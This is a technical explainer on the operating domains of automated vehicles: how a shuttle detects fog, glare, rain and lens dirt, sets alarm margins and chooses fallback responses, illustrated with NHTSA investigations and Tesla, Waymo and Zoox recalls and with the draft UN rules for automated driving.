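The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical list of operating conditions, mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A second standard, OpenODD, from the industry association ASAM, provides a data model and file formats so that software can read a description of the operating domain and check recordings or simulated scenes against it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen is applying OpenODD to its Level 4 ID Buzz vans. Formats still vary. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, a public registry aligned with a 2025 Chinese standard, is meant to make manufacturers' declarations comparable.

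ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD gives an example in which rain is heavy if more than 5 millimetres fall an hour and the drops are larger than 1 millimetre. These values only illustrate the syntax. A car needs to measure both quantities to apply this definition, and rain with smaller drops is never heavy, however much falls. A typical windscreen rain sensor measures neither quantity. It shines infrared light into the glass and estimates how wet the glass is from the light that returns. The shuttle's makers would have to calibrate the sensor against a rain gauge, and might prefer a limit on the rainfall rate alone.

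Their table could begin as follows, with limits and errors invented for illustration:

| Condition | Limit | Instrument | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | On a mapped street | Satellite positioning, lidar matched to the map | 0.3 m |
| Light | At least 1,000 lux | Light sensor, clock | 10% |
| Rain | At most 5 mm per hour | Calibrated rain sensor | 30% |
| Speed | At most 30 km/h | Wheel sensors | 1 km/h |
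| Visibility | At least 110 m, or 60 m at speeds up to 20 km/h | Camera | 25% |
| Road surface | No snow or standing water | Camera, thermometer | Wrong in 3% of checks |
| Lens | At least 95% of the view clear | Camera | 2 percentage points |

The table doesn't mention hail. ASAM distinguishes permissive descriptions, which allow everything they don't exclude, from restrictive ones, which exclude everything they don't allow. A permissive table would let the shuttle drive through hail because nobody thought to exclude it. A restrictive table is safer, but the makers have to list every harmless condition, or the shuttle will stop for something like fallen leaves. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It only requires a description to be complete for the attributes on the chosen list and to place every situation either inside or outside the domain.

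The visibility limit depends on speed, and its values follow from how fog affects the camera. In uniform fog, the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ e^(−kd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and k is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists usually define daytime visibility V as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 per cent of C₀, which gives V = 3/k. Suppose tests show that the shuttle's object detector finds pedestrians reliably when their contrast is at least half of C₀. Its range in fog is then (ln 2)/k, or about 0.23 V. With a visibility of 100 metres, it reliably finds people only up to about 23 metres away.

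At 30 km/h, the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop. If its makers want it to detect people at twice that distance, visibility must be at least 26/0.23, or roughly 110 metres. At 20 km/h, it can stop in just under 7 metres, so 60 metres of visibility is enough. When visibility is 80 metres, the shuttle is outside its domain at 30 km/h but can return to it by slowing down. Below 60 metres, according to the table, it is outside its domain at any speed. Slowing further would shorten the stopping distance, but it would not help other drivers see the shuttle.

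### Conditions that rules can check

The detector only has to compare a measurement with a limit to check place, time, speed and rain. It checks whether the shuttle is on a mapped street, reads the time from the clock and the speed from the wheel sensors, and raises an alarm if a value is out of range.

Rules can also use information that no camera provides. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes map data for this purpose, including regional and legal limits along the car's intended path. For example, the shuttle's map could mark a street as closed to automated vehicles during school hours.

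The measurements can still be wrong. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals and can shift the computed position by several metres, so the shuttle also compares its lidar data with the map. This comparison can also reveal roadworks where the kerbs and lanes no longer match the map. A rain sensor measures a few square centimetres of glass and may read zero if a sticker covers it. The shuttle should therefore raise an alarm when a reading is missing or implausible. If it assumes dry weather instead, a broken sensor can let it drive in rain outside its domain without anyone noticing.

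### Estimating fog, glare and dirt from images

Fog, glare, a wet or snow-covered road and a dirty lens are harder to measure directly. Visibility meters sample the air in only one place, but fog can lie in patches along a street. The makers therefore estimate these conditions from the camera images, which also show how the conditions affect the camera.

The software can estimate visibility using the contrast formula. Suppose the map contains two similar dark lamp posts, 20 and 60 metres ahead, and their measured contrasts against the sky are 0.60 and 0.40. Then k = ln(0.60/0.40)/(60 − 20), or about 0.010 per metre, and visibility is about 300 metres. But the method is sensitive to small errors. If the software measures the second contrast as 0.44 instead of 0.40, the estimate rises to almost 390 metres. The method also requires suitable objects against a clear background, which a narrow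 street may not have.

Alternatively, the makers can train a neural network to estimate visibility from the whole image. They drive past roadside visibility meters in different weather and use the meters' readings as labels. Human labels are cheaper, but people can judge only whether a street looks foggy, and they may disagree about a light mist. A network trained on human labels learns the annotators' threshold for fog, which may not correspond to a visibility of 110 metres.

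Glare detection can begin with a count of the pixels at maximum brightness, but their location matters more than their number. A patch covering 2 per cent of the image is harmless in the sky but could be dangerous if it hides a pedestrian crossing, so the makers might train a network to mark the parts of the road that the camera cannot see. Another network can classify the road surface as dry, wet or snow-covered. A thermometer can provide a check on this classification, since fresh snow is unlikely at 15 °C.

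A smear on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past. Software can detect it by looking for pixels that hardly change over several hundred frames. This method fails when the car is stationary. The software must also ignore the car's own bodywork, which stays in the same place too. Raindrops on the lens last only seconds, which is too short for this method, so developers often train a network to recognise dirt and water by their appearance.

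The makers should test each estimate against a trusted instrument, at values close to the limit. A network that distinguishes clear air from a visibility of 30 metres may be unable to tell 100 metres from 120. As with the wheelchair users in the object detector's test, the makers should count separate episodes of fog, not images. Even if the detector detected fog on all of 30 foggy mornings, its true miss rate could be almost 10 per cent. The makers should also report the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm, because a simple tally counts an alarm that comes one minute late as a success.

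### Perfect separation on synthetic streets

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) describes an early experiment that used a single score for any departure from the training conditions, rather than measuring fog or darkness separately. Sämann and Gross had presented the work at a workshop in January 2021.

They added a second output branch to a trained segmentation network to rebuild the input image from the network's internal features. They froze the original network while training the new branch, so the segmentation results stayed the same. The features contain a third as many numbers as the image. They expected the branch, like an autoencoder, to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

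Sämann and Gross measured the quality of the rebuilt image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared pixel error and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, and an MSE of 0.02 gives about 17. They trained the network on 2,392 images of dawn from Synthia, a dataset of computer-generated city and motorway scenes. They tested it on 1,775 other dawn images and on 13,921 images of ten other conditions, including fog, rain, night and summer.

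Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so a single image with a score of 19 could belong to either group. Averaging the score over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely. At Synthia's five images per second, 50 images cover ten seconds, during which the shuttle would travel 83 metres. If it drove into a fog bank, a running average would take about five seconds to get halfway from the clear-weather score to the fog score.

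The perfect result is weaker than it looks. The 1,775 dawn images make only 35 separate groups of 50, so even with no errors the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent. The groups also come from only two driving sequences, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes. Sämann and Gross showed that some threshold separates their test images, but did not test a preset threshold on new ones.

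Synthia also makes the task easier. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes it as the same traffic situation rendered in different places, weather, light and seasons. Every image belongs to a named condition, so the dataset lacks the borderline cases that a domain detector has to classify, such as gradually thickening mist. Dirt, ageing and automatic exposure change a real camera's images even when the weather stays the same.

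The experiment's main limitation is that it equated the operating domain with the training data. Summer daylight is part of the shuttle's domain, but the experiment counted it as outside because the network had been trained only on dawn data. Sämann and Gross therefore built a novelty detector that works on sequences rather than a domain detector.

The score also did not predict mistakes on individual images. Images from outside the training conditions had far lower segmentation accuracy as a group, but within that group, accuracy fell slightly as the reconstruction improved. A developer could not use the score to pick out the foggy images that the network still segmented well.

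Real footage doesn't automatically solve these problems. Feng et al. used Synthia and ten 20-second scenes of real city driving from nuScenes, which total little more than three minutes. For some of their Synthia tests, they drew fog or rain over existing images, or reduced the brightness to imitate darkness. This makes it possible to compare exactly the same scene with and without fog, but drawn fog may leave traces in the image that real fog doesn't.

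### Margins and hysteresis

Because measurements contain errors, the alarm has to sound before the reading reaches the limit. The shuttle's rain sensor can be wrong by 30 per cent, so when rain reaches the shuttle's limit of 5 millimetres an hour, the sensor may show only 3.5. To catch every exit, the makers must set the alarm at 3.5. But if the sensor reads 30 per cent too high, it will show 3.5 when the true rate is only 2.7, and the shuttle will stop in rain just over half as heavy as its limit. A more accurate sensor would let the shuttle run on more days within the same domain.

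By the same reasoning, the visibility alarm should trigger at about 138 metres instead of 110. Averaging several readings can reduce random errors and allow a smaller margin, but it does not correct a sensor that always reads too low. It also adds a delay, during which conditions may get worse.

An alarm with a single threshold switches on and off repeatedly when readings are close to the limit. With a threshold of 3.5 and readings of 3.4, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.7 in successive minutes, the shuttle leaves its domain, returns and leaves again. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start the alarm and another to end it, as a thermostat does. The makers could start the alarm at 3.5 and end it only after the reading has stayed below 2.5 for five minutes. With the same four readings, the shuttle would raise one alarm and keep it on. However, it would lose some service time after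 the rain had eased.

The makers could also delay the start of the alarm, so that spray from a passing bus does not count as heavy rain. How long they can wait depends on the hazard. Two seconds of spray may be acceptable if lidar still covers the road ahead, but in two seconds of complete glare at 30 km/h, the shuttle travels almost 17 metres without a usable image. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, ask whether a system can tolerate a single brief departure from its domain, or even fairly frequent ones, but leave the question open. It helps to set limits on how far the shuttle drives during a departure and on how many departures occur per hour. A lens that fails for half a second every minute probably needs cleaning, even though no single failure lasts long enough to matter.

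### Forecasting an exit

A shuttle that isn't designed for heavy rain has already left its operating domain if it detects the rain only once it is driving in it. Ideally, it should predict that it will leave the domain while it can still finish its trip or choose another route.

Some exits from the operating domain are predictable months ahead. Sunset times are known in advance, so a shuttle that needs 25 minutes for a loop should not start one 20 minutes before the light falls below its limit. Software can also predict much of the glare by using the date, the time and the map to compute the sun's position relative to the camera on each street of the route. It can then send the shuttle down a parallel street for half an hour to avoid the glare. The calculation can't predict clouds, and it leaves out reflections from glass buildings unless the map includes them.

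For weather, the simplest forecast extends the current trend. If visibility has fallen from 260 metres to 200 in the last minute, it will reach 110 metres in a minute and a half. But if each reading can be off by 25 per cent, the entire fall could be noise, so the software should fit a line through many readings and treat the result as a range of times. Rain radar gives longer notice. If a band of heavy rain is six kilometres away and approaching at 30 km/h, it will arrive in about 12 minutes.

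Other vehicles and the road operator can also help. If one shuttle meets fog by the river, it can warn the nine others before they get there. According to ASAM's concept paper, road operators similarly want to warn vehicles when a route through their network is likely to take them outside their domain. These warnings work best if the operator and manufacturer use the same definitions, which is one reason to have a common format.

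Developers can evaluate these forecasts by measuring what share of real exits were predicted with enough notice, say five minutes, and how many warnings were not followed by an exit. Forecasting does not replace detection, because some exits happen too suddenly to predict, such as when a lorry throws mud over the lens.

### A domain the network does not share

A shuttle can meet every condition in its operating-domain table while its object detector fails. Ryan and McDermid think this problem is inherent in the method, because people define the domain by weather and roads as they understand them, while the network has, in effect, a different domain. They show a photograph of street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. Limits on daylight, rain or visibility would not exclude that wall. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated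 test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of the person's path.

Ryan and McDermid also warn against assuming that conditions people find difficult, such as fog or rain, are equally difficult for a network. The shuttle's rainfall limit of 5 millimetres an hour might be too strict in soft light, but even 2 millimetres an hour might be too much when a low sun shines on a wet road.

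Ryan and McDermid argue that tightening the description of the operating domain or collecting more data fills only some of the gaps, and can create false confidence. They would put more of the effort into investigating where the trained network works, and use the results to build better monitors. They would retrain the network only if a gap poses a serious risk that nothing else in the system can reduce more effectively. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they admit they don't know how feasible the approach is. Engineers would have to translate the network's weaknesses into terms that a safety analysis can use, and repeat at least part of the work after each retraining.

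The human description is still useful despite this objection, because the operator has to know when to send the shuttles out and a regulator has to know what it is approving. Neither can work with a region in a space of 256 features. A reasonable answer is to keep the description and correct its limits with test results. If the makers find that the detector misses many more people on wet roads in low sun, they can add that combination to the table as a separate limit.

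Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, takes this idea further and aims to derive the domain from quantitative safety requirements on the learned components. Offline tests then estimate how likely the system is to fail in each known environment. On the road, a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, combines these estimates with current observations to make its warnings more accurate.

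In a simplified version for the shuttle, suppose its detector misses 2 per cent of nearby pedestrians in light mist and 15 per cent in fog. The camera estimate gives a 70 per cent probability of mist and 30 per cent of fog, so the expected miss rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 15, or 5.9 per cent. If the makers accept at most 3 per cent, the shuttle should treat itself as outside its domain, even though mist is more likely than fog. A domain detector that considered only the most likely weather would let the shuttle continue, because the miss rate in mist is within the limit.

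This method is difficult because it needs so much testing. Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, so testing each combination with 300 separate pedestrians would require about 307,000 pedestrians. The makers can merge combinations that behave alike, or use a model to estimate results for rare combinations from common ones, but the estimates will be least certain for the rarest combinations. The method also covers only the conditions that someone chose to measure. If street art were not one of them, the tests would average results for the painted bus into those for an ordinary sunny day.

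### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) includes software meant to detect when the cameras' view becomes too poor, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether it works. FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. The investigation is useful to anyone building a domain detector because it concerns driving on real roads and NHTSA has published its main questions in unusual detail, but it is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

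In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. As part of this change, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

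NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists 2,410,002 cars and describes the possible problem broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the problem to the detection system, which may fail to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately.

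On the same day, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. The notice that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

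Tesla had added a detection system for common conditions that impair the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect these conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

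Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also noted that Tesla had publicly claimed in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

These documents don't include a failure rate. NHTSA selected the cases because the cars had crashed, so the nine crashes don't show how often the system warned the driver in time and the driver took over. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes in a uniform way, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

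On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, several of which the shuttle's makers could use as a checklist. It defines reduced visibility as dust, fog or light that the car "cannot clear" and that prevents it from correctly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition if wipers and headlights deal with them. This is close to what Ryan and McDermid want, since the boundary depends on where the system stops working.

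NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, and then to alert the driver and to disengage. It also asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Tesla must list any conditions the system cannot recognise.

NHTSA also asks about two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the alarm threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. Changing the alarm threshold to annoy drivers less may delay warnings.

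A warning helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks Tesla why it made the change and for any tests of how it affected drivers, but does not claim that the change caused a crash. It does think the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

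The agency also asks whether Tesla's public statements about the system's limits match what the system does in tests and on the road. It quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these statements have no reason to expect conditions that the system can't handle. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system.

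Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false detections. The extension did not cover the questions about recognition times or the detection software's training data and error counts.

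Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) still describes the case as an engineering analysis. Outsiders may learn little from Tesla's answers even if they are complete. When Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* appeared, NHTSA's page on the investigation had 55 documents, and nearly all of them either were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

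## Choosing what the car does when an alarm sounds

An alarm makes the shuttle safer only if the planner's response lowers the risk. The shuttle cannot stop for every alarm, because a novelty detector with a good test score can still raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. The makers therefore need several responses of different strengths and a rule for choosing between them.

The strongest response to an alarm is the fallback, but most alarms need a milder one. In a fallback, either a person takes over or the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue.

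### Matching the response to the alarm

Slowing down is nearly always useful, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time to record whatever caused the alarm. But if the object detector never finds the obstacle, slowing down only reduces the speed at which the car hits it.

The planner can also treat an unknown object as an obstacle and keep clear of the space it fills. This works well for the overturned trailer. The planner needs the object's position, which a novelty score for the whole image does not provide. It also needs an assumption about how the object might move, since an unrecognised shape at the kerb could be a person in a carnival costume. The drawback is that the shuttle will sometimes stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

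Relying on other sensors helps if the problem affects only the camera. Lidar still measures distances when low sun blinds the camera, but dense fog degrades both. The makers must also have tested the shuttle without its camera at the speed it will be driving, because otherwise nobody has shown that this is safe.

A remote assistant is a person in an operations centre who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. Robotaxi companies differ in how much they use remote staff to monitor and control their vehicles, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If the assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a shuttle moving at 30 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. Remote assistance is therefore too slow to prevent a collision two seconds away, but it can help a shuttle that has already slowed or stopped.

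The other two responses are handing over to a driver, if there is one, and stopping. The shuttle's makers could match all six to the alarms like this, with the limits between rows set by their own tests:

| Alarm | Immediate response | Next step with a driver on call | Next step without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful object in the path | Slow down and treat it as an obstacle | Hand over if there is no room to pass | Stop short of it and ask a remote assistant |
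| Novelty alarm lasting under a second | Stop accelerating and check lidar and radar | None | None |
| Novelty alarm that lasts | Slow until the car can stop within the range that other sensors cover | Hand over | Ask a remote assistant, and pull over if no answer comes |
| Expected domain exit | Keep driving while still inside the domain | Request a handover early enough to stop if the driver doesn't respond | Take another route, or end the trip at a suitable stop |
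| Sudden domain exit | Slow down at once | Request a handover while slowing, then stop if nobody responds | Pull over, or stop in the lane if pulling over is more dangerous |

If two alarms sound together, the planner should follow the more cautious row. It should also apply hysteresis before speeding up again, so that the shuttle doesn't lurch.

### When a driver is on call

Suppose a Level 3 car, whose driver need not be watching the road, is on a motorway at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, when visibility falls to 100 metres. If the system takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a metres per second squared, its stopping distance from speed v is

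d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking. It stops in 90 metres, just within the distance it can see.

During a ten-second handover at constant speed, the car travels 300 metres before the driver starts braking. If a broken-down lorry stands at the limit of visibility, the car reaches it after 3.3 seconds. The system therefore has to slow down immediately and keep driving and braking for obstacles during the handover. Ten seconds of driving and a full stop would fit into 100 metres only if the car were travelling at no more than about 33 km/h.

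Even the 90-metre stop leaves little margin. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs almost 128 metres. The calculation also assumes that the object detector finds the lorry as soon as it comes into view. In the earlier fog example, with visibility of 100 metres, the shuttle's detector reliably found dark-clothed pedestrians only within about 23 metres. A car with that detector would have to slow to roughly 50 km/h to stop in time for such a pedestrian, even on a dry road.

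UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, sets different handover rules for expected and unexpected events. If the system can predict that it will soon have to stop driving, for example because the motorway ends, it must request a handover early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If the event is unexpected, it must request a handover as soon as it detects the problem. The system keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

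A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during a ten-second wait, then another 112.5 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The handover request therefore has to come more than 410 metres before the end of the motorway. A map can give that much notice, but a camera that first detects a fog bank from 100 metres away cannot. An alert that comes immediately before a crash, as NHTSA reported for Tesla's visibility warnings, leaves no time for a handover.

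### When nobody on board can drive

The shuttle has no driver's seat, so nobody on board can take over when an alarm sounds. Its makers must plan how it will handle every alarm on its own, even if remote staff usually help. If the operator's weather forecast shows heavy rain in 12 minutes, the shuttle can finish its loop or let the passengers off at the next covered stop. If a lorry throws mud over the lens, the shuttle has to find somewhere to stop within seconds.

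Under one set of requirements summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Severity matters because the car needs working sensors to pull over. A shuttle that moves to the kerb has to check for cyclists beside it, possibly with the same object detector that the alarm indicates may be unreliable. If lidar still covers that side, the shuttle can pull over slowly. Otherwise, stopping in the lane may be safer, although it blocks the street.

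The term "minimal risk condition" leaves open much of what a car should do when an alarm sounds. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith reports that he has spent four years pushing SAE to add a minimum requirement to the concept in J3016, so that not every stop would qualify. He would class a car waiting for remote assistance as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description.

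The shuttle's makers should set a time limit for every question it sends to a remote assistant. If no answer arrives within, say, 20 seconds, the shuttle should carry out a response chosen in advance, such as pulling into the nearest bus bay. While it waits, it should be stopped or moving at walking pace.

### Why stopping has its own risk

A sudden stop endangers whoever is behind. Suppose a car follows 10 metres behind the shuttle, also at 30 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the shuttle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 6 metres. The following car then has only 16 metres in which to stop, but needs about 18 even if it brakes equally hard. If the shuttle brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, it stops in about 17 metres, which gives the following car about 27. A lasting novelty alarm with nothing detected in the path therefore justifies gentle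 braking, while a man 10 metres ahead justifies braking as hard as possible.

Zoox, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, filed a recall over needless braking in March 2025. NHTSA quotes the company as saying its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard", which could increase the risk of rear-end collisions. The agency counted four collisions that Zoox's automated vehicles had contributed to. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries.

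A stopped car can also hold up a tram or leave its passengers to climb out into traffic. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to companies that operate automated vehicles about emergency scenes. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the agency had documented robotaxis driving into active scenes and others blocking paths. Driving on and stopping can both be wrong at such scenes, so the car has to recognise them early enough to stay out.

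A rule against blocking others can go wrong too. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo states that some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The defect description also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that the rule against blocking others overrode a stop that should have continued.

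### The UN rules for automated driving

Wider UN rules that are not yet in force should soon cover vehicles like the shuttle. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving systems. Both have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

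UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the framework as adopted, but countries can still object to Regulation 185. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gives them six months to do so, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth object. The earliest date is therefore about 30 January 2027, and a UN official quoted by CTV News also expects it to take effect in January. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

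According to AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no one is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the minimal risk condition.

How the two kinds of system should differ when they do this is still partly unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* (2026) records that experts recommended leaving out an explanation that implied such differences because the working group had not fully explored them.

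SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal to the working group, points out another gap. The April 2026 draft required a report when a system failed to reach its safe state, but not when it reached that state in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. For example, a shuttle that reached its safe state by stopping across a tram line would not have triggered this report. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

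The rules therefore leave much of the decision to the manufacturer. In a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the working group's Japanese co-chair says that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The shuttle's makers would have to justify their choice of stopping places with evidence from the streets where it runs. The details may change, since at least two rounds of amendments are expected, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to another document listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

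### Waymo's cars in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), citing a local newspaper, reports that floodwater from a creek overtook the car and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April.

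In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car was on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour when it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to the filing, 3,791 vehicles have this defect and may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

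The filing shows that the software recognised a possible hazard and responded too weakly. The field for the cause is empty, so any explanation is an inference. The planner may have had a rule that allowed slow driving through water that might be hazardous, which would be a fault in the choice of response. Alternatively, the software may have detected the water but underestimated its depth, which a camera cannot measure from the surface alone. That would be partly a fault in perception. In either case, a car following the table's row for doubtful objects would have stopped before the water and asked for help. The filing does not mention any request for remote assistance.

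Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, narrowed the operating domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This keeps cars away from water but doesn't improve how they respond if they meet it. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. Waymo told the *Los Angeles Times* that it was working on additional software safeguards (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*, 2026).

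### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars responded. They are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

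Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. A small example shows why they stopped working at scale. Suppose one assistant handles requests from ten shuttles, and each request takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, each shuttle sends one request an hour, so the assistant is busy for five minutes an hour. In a blackout, each shuttle reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and sends a request there. The assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, or 12 per shuttle, so each shuttle gets through one junction every five minutes and spends three of those minutes stopped. The average request rate on ordinary days would not have revealed this problem, because a blackout makes all the shuttles send requests at once.

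Waymo's statement confirms that there was a backlog, but doesn't explain why its staff could not clear it or how many cars stopped in traffic. Smith speculates that the wireless network may have failed, the cars may have rejected every suggestion the assistants could make, or the company may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. A complete loss of communication is unlikely, since Waymo's later account suggests that its cars sent many requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste time, because a car with permission to go may still be stuck behind one without it.

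The cars seem to have recognised the dark signals, and they already had a rule for crossing them. The weak point was the cars' behaviour while they waited for an answer. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross such junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help in the next blackout, but a flood or an earthquake could cause a similar spike in requests about other problems. Smith wants companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications. The shuttle's operator could rehearse by having all ten shuttles ask for help within the same minute.

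### Construction zones and smoke

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's updated filing of 2 July, gives a fuller account.

On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

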